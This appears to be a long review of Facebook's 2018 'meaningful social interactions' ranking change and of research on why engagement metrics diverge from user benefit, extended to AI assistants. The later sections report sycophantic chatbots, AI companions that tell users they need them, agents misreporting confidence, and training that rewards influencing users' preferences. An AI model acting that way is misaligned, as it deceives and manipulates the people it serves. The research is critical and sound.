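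The parties knew their own posting habits and could see how each post performed, so their accounts deserve some weight. But they also had a reason to blame Facebook for attacks they had chosen to make, and the Polish figure is an estimate. Hagey and Horwitz cite one outside measurement from Spain, in which the firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and society rose 43 percent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in the fall of 2017. The conflict over Catalonia, rather than MSI, could explain much of that rise.

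Data from outside Facebook are consistent with the complaints. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) reported figures from NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media. Engagement in the first months of 2019 was 50 percent higher than in 2018 and about 10 percent higher than in 2017. The angry reaction was the most common emoji response to political content. Nieman Lab cautioned that the same stories might have risen without a boost from the ranking.

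### The Italian and American surveys

Germano and colleagues studied whether MSI changed people's politics. They start from a model in which readers click on news articles and sometimes also "highlight" them by liking or sharing. A click adds 1 to an article's popularity score, and a click with a highlight adds $1+\eta$. The platform ranks popular articles higher, so later readers click on them more. They model MSI as an increase in $\eta$.

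The result depends on who highlights. In the model, people with more extreme views are more likely to highlight political news, an assumption taken from earlier research. Raising $\eta$ then promotes articles that appeal to those people. Moderates see and click more of these articles, which promotes the articles further, and engagement rises along with misinformation and polarization. But if people of all views are equally likely to highlight what they agree with, as they might be with reviews or practical advice, raising $\eta$ makes clicks cluster closer to the truth. This could help explain why the same formula improved some parts of the feed and damaged others.

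The study used opinion surveys conducted in Italy by the polling company Ipsos from June 2017 to June 2018, with 26,558 responses. It compared people who used the internet to form their political opinions with people who didn't, before and after Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI) change began. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any change that affected both groups equally. Before MSI, 36 percent of respondents placed themselves outside the political center, center-left or center-right. Afterward, that share rose by about 5 percentage points more among people who used the internet to form their political opinions than among those who didn't.

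Affective polarization, which is warmth toward one's own party combined with hostility toward others, also rose. The article's table shows a rise of 0.067 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.57, a modest effect of about 0.12 standard deviations, although the article's text gives the effect as about 0.9.

The Ipsos survey had no question about Facebook, so Germano and colleagues substituted political use of the internet. That is reasonable in a country where about 60 percent of the population used Facebook, but the measure also includes people who read newspapers online. Timing is a bigger problem, because Italy held a general election in March 2018 and the effect becomes statistically clear only from the third month after the ranking change. The researchers got larger estimates when they excluded interviews from January to March, which makes the campaign an unlikely explanation, but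 people who followed politics online could still have reacted differently to the election's outcome.

They also analyzed American surveys by the Pew Research Center, which did ask about Facebook. The share of people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative was 19 percent before the change. It then rose by 4 to 7 points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media. The researchers had only six survey waves between January 2016 and July 2019, so it is hard to check whether the two groups were already diverging before the change.

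Together, the surveys make it more likely that MSI increased political extremism somewhat, but they don't separate the formula's effect from the effects of everything else Facebook did in 2018. On the January earnings call, for example, Zuckerberg also announced that the feed would show more news from broadly trusted sources.

### Cutting the value of anger

In 2017, before the meaningful-interactions change, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort and showed a stronger response. According to Nieman Lab (2021), a staffer asked internally early on whether this would put more controversial than agreeable content in the feed.

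In 2018 Facebook lowered the weight of every reaction to that of four likes. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic posts and false health claims. Employees proposed giving different emotions different weights, but the company dropped a worldwide version of the plan at the last minute. A staffer later wrote that "the voice of caution won out." Some employees had defended anger, and one pointed out that posts that provoke it may be essential to protests against corrupt regimes.

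In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to one and a half likes. That September, it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. According to an internal document Metz quotes, the team chose between zero and 0.5 for anger by asking the communications department which value would be "more externally defendable."

According to Merrill and Oremus, Facebook's data scientists found that after the final change users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their overall activity was unaffected. About three years after staff first raised concerns, the feared loss of engagement apparently proved negligible, at least for this reaction.

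The result makes sense because the angry reaction was rare. Users clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion times for "love" and 63 billion for likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have made up less than 2 percent of the points from these three responses. They were concentrated on bad posts, so removing their points could still improve the feed. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Washington Post's headline singled out anger when Facebook had given all five new emojis the same extra weight. Wolfe (2021) added that news organizations profit from outrage too. The headline did overstate the angry emoji's importance, since a long hostile comment was worth 30 points, compared with at most five for an angry reaction.

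### Removing downstream MSI

Problems with comments and reshares were harder to fix because increasing them was central to MSI's purpose. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares," posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. In the spring of 2020 Facebook reduced the role of downstream MSI for civic and health content, after early tests indicated that this reduced the spread of false information.

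Hagey and Horwitz give no figure for how much the change reduced engagement, but they describe why Facebook didn't extend it. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook apply it more widely. In an April 2020 memo, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That condition was hard to meet. Facebook measured success by MSI, and the proposed fix reduced the spread of some posts that people would comment on and reshare. A version that prevented many hostile arguments would probably have lowered MSI, because the metric counted each missing argument as a loss. The fix could easily meet the condition only if it changed little or if people replaced the lost interactions with others.

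Facebook's older method, penalizing bad posts after scoring them, could fail when a post's score was extremely high. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Halving such a score, a common penalty, still left the post at the top of the feed. Facebook also found that people were exploiting the comment weights. Until it stopped counting single-character comments in 2020, a comment containing only a period counted as much as 15 likes.

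In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content. Lars Backstrom, its vice president of engineering, told the Wall Street Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that Facebook's further adjustments to how it treated news made news less visible.

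### Facebook's defense and the limits of the leaks

A Facebook spokesperson replied publicly, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The company pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had grown for decades before social media existed. It also maintained that meaningful engagement with friends and family is better for people's well-being than the alternative.

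Political division had long been rising before MSI, so the change did not create it. Facebook's own researchers had made a narrower claim, that the ranking encouraged publishers and parties to post more divisive material. The earlier rise doesn't count against that claim, since a ranking change can add to a trend it didn't start. A spokeswoman made the more relevant point to CNN that MSI wasn't a "sea change," because likes, comments and shares had already affected ranking. If so, Facebook's critics may be attributing to the 2018 formula some effects that began earlier.

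The leaked documents are strong evidence of what Facebook's employees knew and decided. They record the weights, launch dates and internal arguments, and employees wrote them for colleagues. They are weaker evidence of MSI's effects on the world, because many of the memos came from employees whose job was to find harm, and colleagues sometimes disagreed with them. The collection also has gaps. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin call it "fragmented" in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, and they withheld two parts of a five-part series of notes on the MSI metric as too sensitive to publish.

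Even a complete set of Facebook's A/B tests wouldn't show how much MSI changed politics. Both groups in such a test live in the same country and see posts from the same parties. If a Polish party turns negative because most voters have the new ranking, voters in the comparison group see its attacks too, so the test would miss that part of the harm. Surveys of whole populations, like those Germano and colleagues used, can include it, but their results also reflect other events.

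### What the score left out

On the January 2018 earnings call, an analyst asked how Facebook would define success. Zuckerberg said it would count the interactions, on and off the platform, that people reported as meaningful. He added that Facebook had for years asked a panel of thousands of people about the best content they had seen. Such a count would still have depended on people's memory and honesty, but it would have been much closer to measuring benefit.

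Facebook asked people which kinds of feedback they generally found meaningful, and the MSI formula then gave points to every interaction of those kinds. People may be right that comments usually mean more to them than likes, but this is little evidence that a particular comment did. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the research seemed limited because Facebook's document didn't mention asking about the content of posts or comments. The survey's most useful finding may have been that who people interacted with mattered more to them than how. The formula took account of this, but it still gave a long comment from a stranger as many points as nine likes from friends.

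MSI therefore replaced one kind of engagement with another. Mosseri had told CNN that Facebook was slightly overvaluing time and undervaluing meaningful interactions, and the company responded by giving more weight to comments, reactions and reshares. These were still recorded behavior, and the score did not measure whether an exchange had been good for anyone. Two friends who fell out over Dan's bike lane earned him as many points as two who worked out their differences.

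## Models of why engagement and benefit diverge

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that engagement and benefit would diverge even if a company cared only about making its users happy. Such a company would still judge happiness by what people do, and people often do things they would rather not. Their example is a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, although the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. Facebook's advertising business may therefore not be the only reason for the gap between meaningful social interactions, as Facebook measures them, and actual benefit.

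### One more item

One model treats a user as having two decision-making systems. An impulsive "system 1" reacts only to the item on the screen, while a reflective "system 2" looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. System 2 decides whether to continue only when the item doesn't appeal to system 1.

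In a simplified case, impulse alone makes a user continue after each item with probability $p$, so the expected session is $1 + p + p^2 + \dots = 1/(1-p)$ items. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the session from 2 items to 10. The user's expected total benefit then falls from −0.2 to −1 if each item is worth −0.1 to them, but rises from 0.2 to 1 if each is worth +0.1. The company's logs would look the same in both cases.

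But why would anyone open an app that only makes them worse off? In the full model, the items are worth something at first. It has four quantities:

- $\bar v$, the average value of an item while system 2 is still interested
- $q$, the "span," or the probability after each item that system 2 wants more
- $p$, the "moreishness," or the probability that an item triggers system 1
- $W$, the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time an item takes

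While system 2 is interested, each item brings a net benefit of $\bar v - W$, and this phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Then the interest runs out, but the user can't leave until system 1 lets go. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs $W$ and gives nothing back. The expected net benefit $S$ and session length $T$ are therefore

$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

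If $E[S]$ would be negative, system 2 stays away, and both are zero.

With $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, increasing moreishness has these effects:

| Moreishness $p$ | Expected items per session | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A team running A/B tests on session length would launch every change down to the fourth row and then lose the user altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues call quitting this way going "cold turkey." They prove that when only moreishness varies, the version with the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit.

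Better content can also lengthen sessions, so session length alone doesn't show how much the user benefits. With no moreishness and a span of 0.8, the user consumes five items on average, the same as in the table's third row, but the net benefit is 10 instead of 1.

More moreish content can also be better, because things that are hard to put down are often good. If value rises with moreishness, say $\bar v = 3 + 2p$, net benefit increases from 4 at $p = 0$ to 5 at $p = 0.5$. It falls only beyond that point, reaching zero at about $p = 0.88$, where the average session is more than nine items long.

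Engagement and benefit can also diverge without a lapse of self-control. The researchers prove that if the most engaging content isn't the most beneficial, either it is more moreish or it has a longer span and a lower value per item. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. Suppose each video takes time worth 1 to the user. If a single video is worth 5 and teaches the whole lesson, the net benefit is 4. If the same lesson takes four videos on average, each worth 1.5, the net benefit is 2 and the session is four times as long. An assistant that spreads one answer over four replies would likewise increase engagement and reduce benefit, even though the user would have good reason to read every reply.

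Maximizing engagement works nearly as well as maximizing benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same per item. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a company to investigate whether its product meets those conditions. It could insert breaks, after which people who still want more will carry on and people who were staying only on impulse will tend to leave. It could ask people how satisfied they were and compare their answers across session lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. It could also track the number of visitors alongside session length, because as content becomes more moreish, people with better things to do stop visiting and the rest stay longer.

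The model leaves out habit, and it assumes that system 2 correctly foresees how much time system 1 will waste. Field experiments have since measured people's self-control problems with social media, but the model shows only that engagement and benefit can diverge and doesn't estimate how often they do.

### Inferring value from a rare signal

Facebook's team chose how many points a comment was worth. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) instead treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and infer from data how strongly each behavior indicates it. Their method requires one "anchor," a behavior whose relation to value they assume. For notifications on Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody who clicked it had valued the notification.

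In a hypothetical example, people click the button on 2 percent of the notifications they don't value and never on the ones they do. If they click it on 0.8 percent of the notifications they open, then 40 percent of opened notifications were unwanted and 60 percent were valued. If they click it on only 0.2 percent of those they reply to, then 90 percent of those were valued. Researchers can therefore use these rare clicks to estimate how often each more common action, such as opening or replying, indicates value.

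This works only if the anchor meets four conditions. It must carry information about value whatever else the user has done. It must not lead to other behavior that the model counts. The meaning of a click on it can't depend on what the user did beforehand. The designers must also know the probability that a user who clicked it valued the item, which Milli and colleagues set at zero. "Favorite" would be a poor anchor because people also favorite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

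An early version of the team's model wrongly treated clicking on a notification as evidence against valuing it, lowering the probability from 0.5 to 0.32. People often looked at a notification before deciding to reject it, so they used the button more often on clicked notifications for a reason unrelated to value. (In the invented example, the 2 percent would then differ between opened and unopened notifications.) Once the model allowed for this, a click raised the probability to 0.65, watching a video to 0.77 and replying to 0.93.

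That ordering seems sensible, but the researchers had revised the model partly because an earlier one didn't match their expectations, so the match is weak evidence for the model. They recommend checking such a measure against surveys but didn't do so here. They also assumed that notifications sent at random had no value for anyone. The model put the probability of value at 0.95 when someone lingered on a tweet for more than 12 seconds, though people could easily linger that long on a tweet that upset them.

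If Kleinberg and colleagues are right that people can scroll on impulse, "See less often" has a deeper weakness as an anchor. Clicking it takes deliberate, system 2 thinking, so a person who scrolls compulsively may never do it and would then look well served. A chatbot's thumbs-down button has the same weakness, since few people would press it on an answer that flattered them.

### What brings people back

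Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look for value between sessions instead of within them. An hour of junk may leave someone with an urge to open the app again that evening, but the urge soon passes. If a session was useful, the person still has a reason to return next week. The researchers, who worked at Meta, model a user's visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while:

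$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[\alpha_1 \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2 \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')}\right].$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is the rate of visits at time $t$, $\mu$ is a constant background rate, and the sum runs over past visits at times $t'$. A session's moreishness triggers $\alpha_1$ further visits on average and its usefulness triggers $\alpha_2$. These effects fade at rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ respectively, and the model assumes $\beta_1$ is larger.

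In simulations by Agarwal and colleagues, the effect of impulse on return visits usually decayed at a rate of 4, and the effect of usefulness at a rate of 1. Suppose a session triggers as many return visits through impulse as through usefulness. Immediately afterward, impulse contributes four times as much as usefulness to the chance of a visit. One unit of time later, usefulness contributes five times as much as impulse. Because the totals are equal, a count of return visits can't separate the two, but the timing of the visits can. The researchers therefore warn against simply maximizing daily active users, because a company could do so by triggering impulses often enough.

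They prove that a company with enough data could recover both effects, given some technical conditions. One condition, that what people see can't depend on when they visited before, would be hard to meet in practice because a personalized feed learns from every visit.

In tests on a simulated user with 1,000 items to choose from, the method recovered the user's two sets of preferences well when impulse faded much faster than usefulness. Recommending by estimated usefulness then gave the user the most benefit possible, while recommending by a mixture of impulse and usefulness gave about half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly. When both faded at the same rate, the estimates had very large errors. The simulated user behaved exactly as the model assumes, so these results test only the statistical method. The researchers had no data on whether real people behave that way.

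The method therefore depends on impulse fading between sessions. Habit, loneliness and attachment don't fade that quickly, and Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. The method would classify anything that still brings people back after a week as usefulness, and the company would then recommend more of whatever strengthened it.

AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, are the clearest case. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that they elicit unusually strong attachment because they seem to understand, don't judge and are always available. They also prompt users to take care of them, which he considers a separate route to engagement. Participants interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that said they needed their users. One constantly asked its user to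 reassure it of her love. A person who returns because staying away feels like neglect may keep returning for months, whether or not the conversations help.

*Brainrot* (2026), a review of research on AI and addiction, describes a study of AI friendship apps by Marriott and Pitardi. Loneliness and fear of being judged predicted addiction to the apps but had no direct effect on well-being. The user's relationship with the AI affected well-being but not addiction. If that pattern holds more widely, the factors that bring people back compulsively are different from those that help them.

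The return model can also miss real help. It assumes that a useful session always makes another visit more likely, but a tenant who gets her deposit back with an assistant's advice no longer needs advice about it. Ben, the invented user who chats to avoid a decision, stopped using the version of the product that was better for him.

A return visit is good evidence that an assistant helped if the person's need recurs and little besides the usefulness of earlier visits draws them back. Someone who uses an assistant for a spreadsheet every Monday and could switch to a rival in a minute comes close to meeting both conditions. Agarwal and colleagues claim only that, across many users, their method should be a better guide than engagement, and they cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention go together. That link is plausible for a general-purpose product, but much less so for one designed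 to make users miss it when they are away.

### Products that write their own content

Unlike a feed, which chooses among posts that other people wrote, a chatbot composes each reply for its reader, so it can vary the length, the tone and how much it agrees. The user can also resist, and in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how much foresight that takes.

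In this model, system 2 decides whether to engage, system 1 determines for how long, and the algorithm learns from the user's choices which of two kinds of content to offer. In its chatbot examples, an engineer wants a quick answer, while a student benefits from a long conversation. A therapy chatbot can sustain longer conversations by validating the user's feelings, even if that delays progress.

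Say the engineer gets a reward $r_b$ from a quick answer and a smaller reward $r_a$ from a chatty one that holds him longer. If most other users give the system reason to be chatty, he has to refuse chatty answers to teach it what he wants, and each refusal costs him $r_a$. This is worth it only if his horizon, roughly the number of future interactions he takes into account, is longer than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}.$$

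If a quick answer is worth 1 to a user and a chatty one is worth 0.8, the user has to look five interactions ahead to hold out for the quick one. If the chatty answer is worth 0.95, the user has to look 20 ahead. Users therefore need the most patience when the chatty answer is almost as good as the quick one they want, and a user with less patience than that accepts the chatty answer every time.

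A signal that takes a little effort to send helps. Suppose the engineer can press a button that requires 0.1 in effort, and he spends twice as long on chatty answers as on quick ones. The button reduces the required horizon from 5 interactions to 3.5, because he can show what he wants without giving up the chatty answer entirely. This is a good argument for such buttons, although Shirali assumes that users know which content is better for them.

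Users may not know when an assistant is being sycophantic, meaning that it flatters or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Cheng and Reshidi (2026) show in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* that a company could have a reason to make its assistant sycophantic even if users didn't reward agreement. In their model, the user doesn't know how reliable the assistant is on a given subject, and the company wants it to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shading some answers toward what users already believe. If they check all answers at the same rate, it does best by exaggerating in the other direction. No pattern of checking makes truthful answers the company's best policy. A reflective user would check surprising answers, so the distortion here comes from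 deliberate thinking (system 2) rather than impulse.

The effects of a chatbot's agreement can also build up over a conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates his beliefs perfectly from the evidence as he understands it. The user almost never became 99 percent sure of something false with an impartial chatbot, but he did so more often with more sycophantic chatbots. Such a conversation could be long and leave the user satisfied, without any failure of self-control on his part.

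A conversation can change what people want as well as what they believe. Ordinary models of AI training use a fixed reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which scores the result $s'$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) replaces it with $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the AI's actions can change. The paper shows that existing training methods may then reward a system for influencing people in questionable ways.

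A man who likes writing his own letters might use an assistant for a year and come to prefer having it write them. Each letter the assistant writes is a small loss by his old preferences and a gain by his new ones. A company that trains on current approval would count the change as a success. It might be right, since people also come to like opera through repeated exposure, but his approval after the change isn't enough to show that the change was good for him.

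### What choices do reveal

A defender of engagement metrics could cite Kleinberg and colleagues' own model in reply. In the model, system 2 governs the decision to visit, and users open the app only when the expected benefit is at least zero, so no one expects to be worse off for visiting. The assumption of revealed preference therefore holds for the decision to visit, though not for the time spent afterward. This partly supports Zuckerberg's "basic assumption" that people use valuable things more.

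This guarantee is weak, because a visit with a net benefit of zero looks the same as one with a net benefit of 10. It also disappears when people misjudge themselves, which Harris thought they regularly do. In the table's last row, a visit would leave the user 1.67 worse off, so someone with accurate expectations stays away, but someone who believes that $p$ is 0.5 expects a benefit of 3 and goes.

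Research on AI advice finds a similar divide between informed and naive users. In the model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), users who know how sycophantic an assistant tends to be discount its advice correctly on average, while users who underestimate its sycophancy treat some of the flattery as evidence. *The Confidence Game* (2026) combines a model of users with the measured behavior of AI agents that misreport their confidence. Users who believed those reports lost 68 percent of what they could have gained by delegating work to honest agents. Users' choices are better evidence of benefit when users know how the assistant tends to mislead them.

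Another reply is that competition protects users even if they aren't experts. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a company that can place advertisements in an assistant's answers. Advertisements bring in money now but drive users away later, and competition shifts the company's best policy toward answers without them. This result makes sense for advertisements, which people notice and dislike. But in the model, every ad-free answer that a user accepts makes the user more likely to stay, whether it helped or merely flattered them. The model has no separate term for benefit, so it can't show retention and benefit diverging. When people enjoy something that harms them, competition may lead companies to supply more of it, as Harris argued about autoplay.

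The reply is most convincing when it points to other choices users make, such as setting a time limit or adding break reminders to their feeds. These choices also reveal preferences, and users make them when system 1 isn't in control. Kleinberg and colleagues propose tracking how many users add breaks as a platform optimizes for engagement. If the number rises, the platform is probably gaining minutes in ways that leave users worse off. This measure relies on users' choices without treating every scroll as deliberate, but it works only for products that let users add breaks.

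### Whether the reflective self is right

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could say a person has two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they stipulate that system 2's are the "actual" ones. A critic could reasonably ask why what we resolve to do should count for more than what we enjoy. For example, a nurse who has resolved to read only serious articles may call an hour of silly videos a waste, even though it was the first rest she had all day.

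*Reflecti-Mate* (2026) makes a related criticism of tools built on the two-system idea, which is that they often treat emotion and intuition as sources of bias and do little to support them. The paper instead presents a chatbot for thinking through decisions that asks people to reflect on their feelings as well as their reasons. Caution can also hurt users. In *The Confidence Game*, a sophisticated user who started out too suspicious did worse than the naive one when enough of the agents were trustworthy.

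These are reasons to doubt any single judgment a person makes on reflection, but they don't make minutes of use a better measure of benefit. The nurse's hour might have been good for her, but not because of its length. Understanding why she had been tired could change her judgment of the hour, but not the time logged.

The timing of reflection also matters. Companies commonly train assistants on ratings that people give right after reading an answer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that such ratings can mislead when an answer's consequences come later. *RLHS* (2025) tested this by having people rate an assistant's help twice, the second time after learning how things would turn out. People's first ratings correlated significantly with how well the advice served them when the model had been trained on simulated hindsight,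 but not when it had been trained on immediate feedback.

A chatbot can argue that its user is right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to supply only confirming examples. The researchers argue that such exchanges feel productive while leaving people strongly committed to a belief on little evidence. A survey at the end of the session would record how productive the exchange felt.

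Considered judgments are therefore better evidence of benefit when people make them some time after the conversation and know what came of it. Ben might sincerely report on Tuesday night that his hour with the assistant had helped him think, but he could judge that better a month later, when he still hadn't made the decision.

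## Experiments and redesigns on feeds after 2018

Since 2018, researchers have paid people to quit social media and altered people's feeds to find out how far engagement and benefit diverge. These experiments measure different kinds of downsides. People may wish they had scrolled less even if it didn't harm them, and scrolling may lower their mood whether or not they regret it. A feed that its users enjoy may also leave other people worse off.

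### Use that people would cut

Economists split addiction into habit formation, in which using a product today makes a person want it more later, and self-control problems, in which people plan to use it less and then don't. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 to measure both. About 2,000 American adults, recruited through Facebook advertisements, installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

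To measure habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

To measure self-control, researchers gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app that took effect the next day. Although it was optional and unpaid, 89 percent used it, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

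Someone who will pay for a limit on their own app use presumably expects to overuse the app without one. Willingness to pay is therefore better evidence of overuse than a survey in which people say they are on their phones too much. The objection that limits are paternalistic also largely doesn't apply, since people chose these limits themselves. But the researchers guided participants in setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and think merely offering the tool would have had a smaller effect.

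"Digital Addiction" applies a model of how people choose to its experimental results and estimates that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 percent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate is under 10 minutes for 22 percent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 percent.

The excess minutes seem to have cost people surprisingly little. Under simplifying assumptions, Allcott and colleagues put the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks. At 48 excess minutes a day, or about 17 hours over that period, the average loss was about 27 cents an hour. This is plausible if most overuse means staying a little longer than intended, when the next video is still worth nearly as much as the alternative. For all American users, the loss is about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the value people get from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300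 billion. People can apparently be better off for having a product even when almost a third of the time they spend on it goes against their own plans.

In March 2026, the jury in the Los Angeles trial at which Zuckerberg had testified found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The experiment has limited bearing on that verdict because its participants were adults with an average age of 34, it took place before short videos had spread across most feeds, and its results are not evidence of what the companies intended.

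### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

People in the same experiment who were paid to cut down reported slightly better well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. The improvement was mostly in concentration and distraction, and happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. In an earlier study, which Allcott and other colleagues published in 2020, people who gave up Facebook for four weeks also improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an overall index of well-being.

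*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much larger test, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who each spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. Meta's researchers took part, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. The team offered a random 27 percent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups deactivated their accounts, neither had an obvious reason to expect to feel better than the other.

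Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.060 would move someone from the middle to just ahead of 52 percent of people. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. For comparison, they cite an average improvement of 0.27 from psychological interventions.

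The averages may hide larger effects on some people. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. The study also probably missed the people who value a platform most, because it included only those willing to leave for $25 a week.

According to phone records, people spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore compares Instagram with other apps, and it can't show what an extra half hour outdoors would have done. The time people spend on one company's apps may fall with little change in how they spend their day.

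### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

In these experiments, the people who quit had friends who were still using the platform. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) also asked what people would pay for their friends to quit with them. More than 1,000 American college students put prices on different ways of giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They knew the researchers might later make them a real offer at a random price if their answers implied they would accept it, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

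| Current users' answers, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if the researchers also ask the other participants to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for all participants, themselves included, to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who put a negative value on the platform's presence on campus | 60% | 46% |

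The averages can be combined on a scale where a campus without TikTok counts as zero. The average TikTok user is at −$24 when everyone else on campus uses it too. Quitting alone would cost that student another $55, bringing the total to −$79, so the student stays. Among users who stayed on a platform they wished didn't exist, 40 percent on TikTok and 76 percent on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

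A student in this position could have perfect self-control, judge every visit correctly, and still wish the app didn't exist. This is a serious problem for revealed preference, which still applied to the decision to visit in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Opening TikTok, even every day, shows that she prefers it to being left out, but not that she prefers it to a campus without TikTok.

The prices call for some caution, because a bid has little consequence if the event will probably never happen. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the experiment, explains that the researchers would carry out the joint deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students. Students put the chance of this at about 45 percent for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform,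 so disbelief doesn't seem to explain the negative prices.

Alternatively, students may have been expressing disapproval of social media. The researchers repeated the exercise with map apps, which students valued positively, so the questions themselves don't produce negative answers. But hardly anyone disapproves of maps, so this result doesn't rule out disapproval. When asked more plainly, only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57 percent of Instagram users. This is puzzling because TikTok users would pay four times as much to be rid of TikTok for a month as Instagram users would to be rid of Instagram. The evidence that users are trapped is good, but the dollar figures are rough.

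Private conversations with an assistant should create less of this pressure than a social network does, though a student may still feel she has to use an assistant because her classmates do.

### What Twitter's algorithm chose

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied individual posts. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm had picked for them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then read the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

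Readers rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm only slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the political tweets it chose lower than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed far more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations) and left readers angrier (by 0.37).

The algorithm's effect on use was much larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter experiment in which people with a chronological feed saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day. The comparison isn't quite fair, since someone who reads many more tweets that are each a little better might get more out of Twitter in total. That depends on whether the extra tweets were worth the time, which neither study measured.

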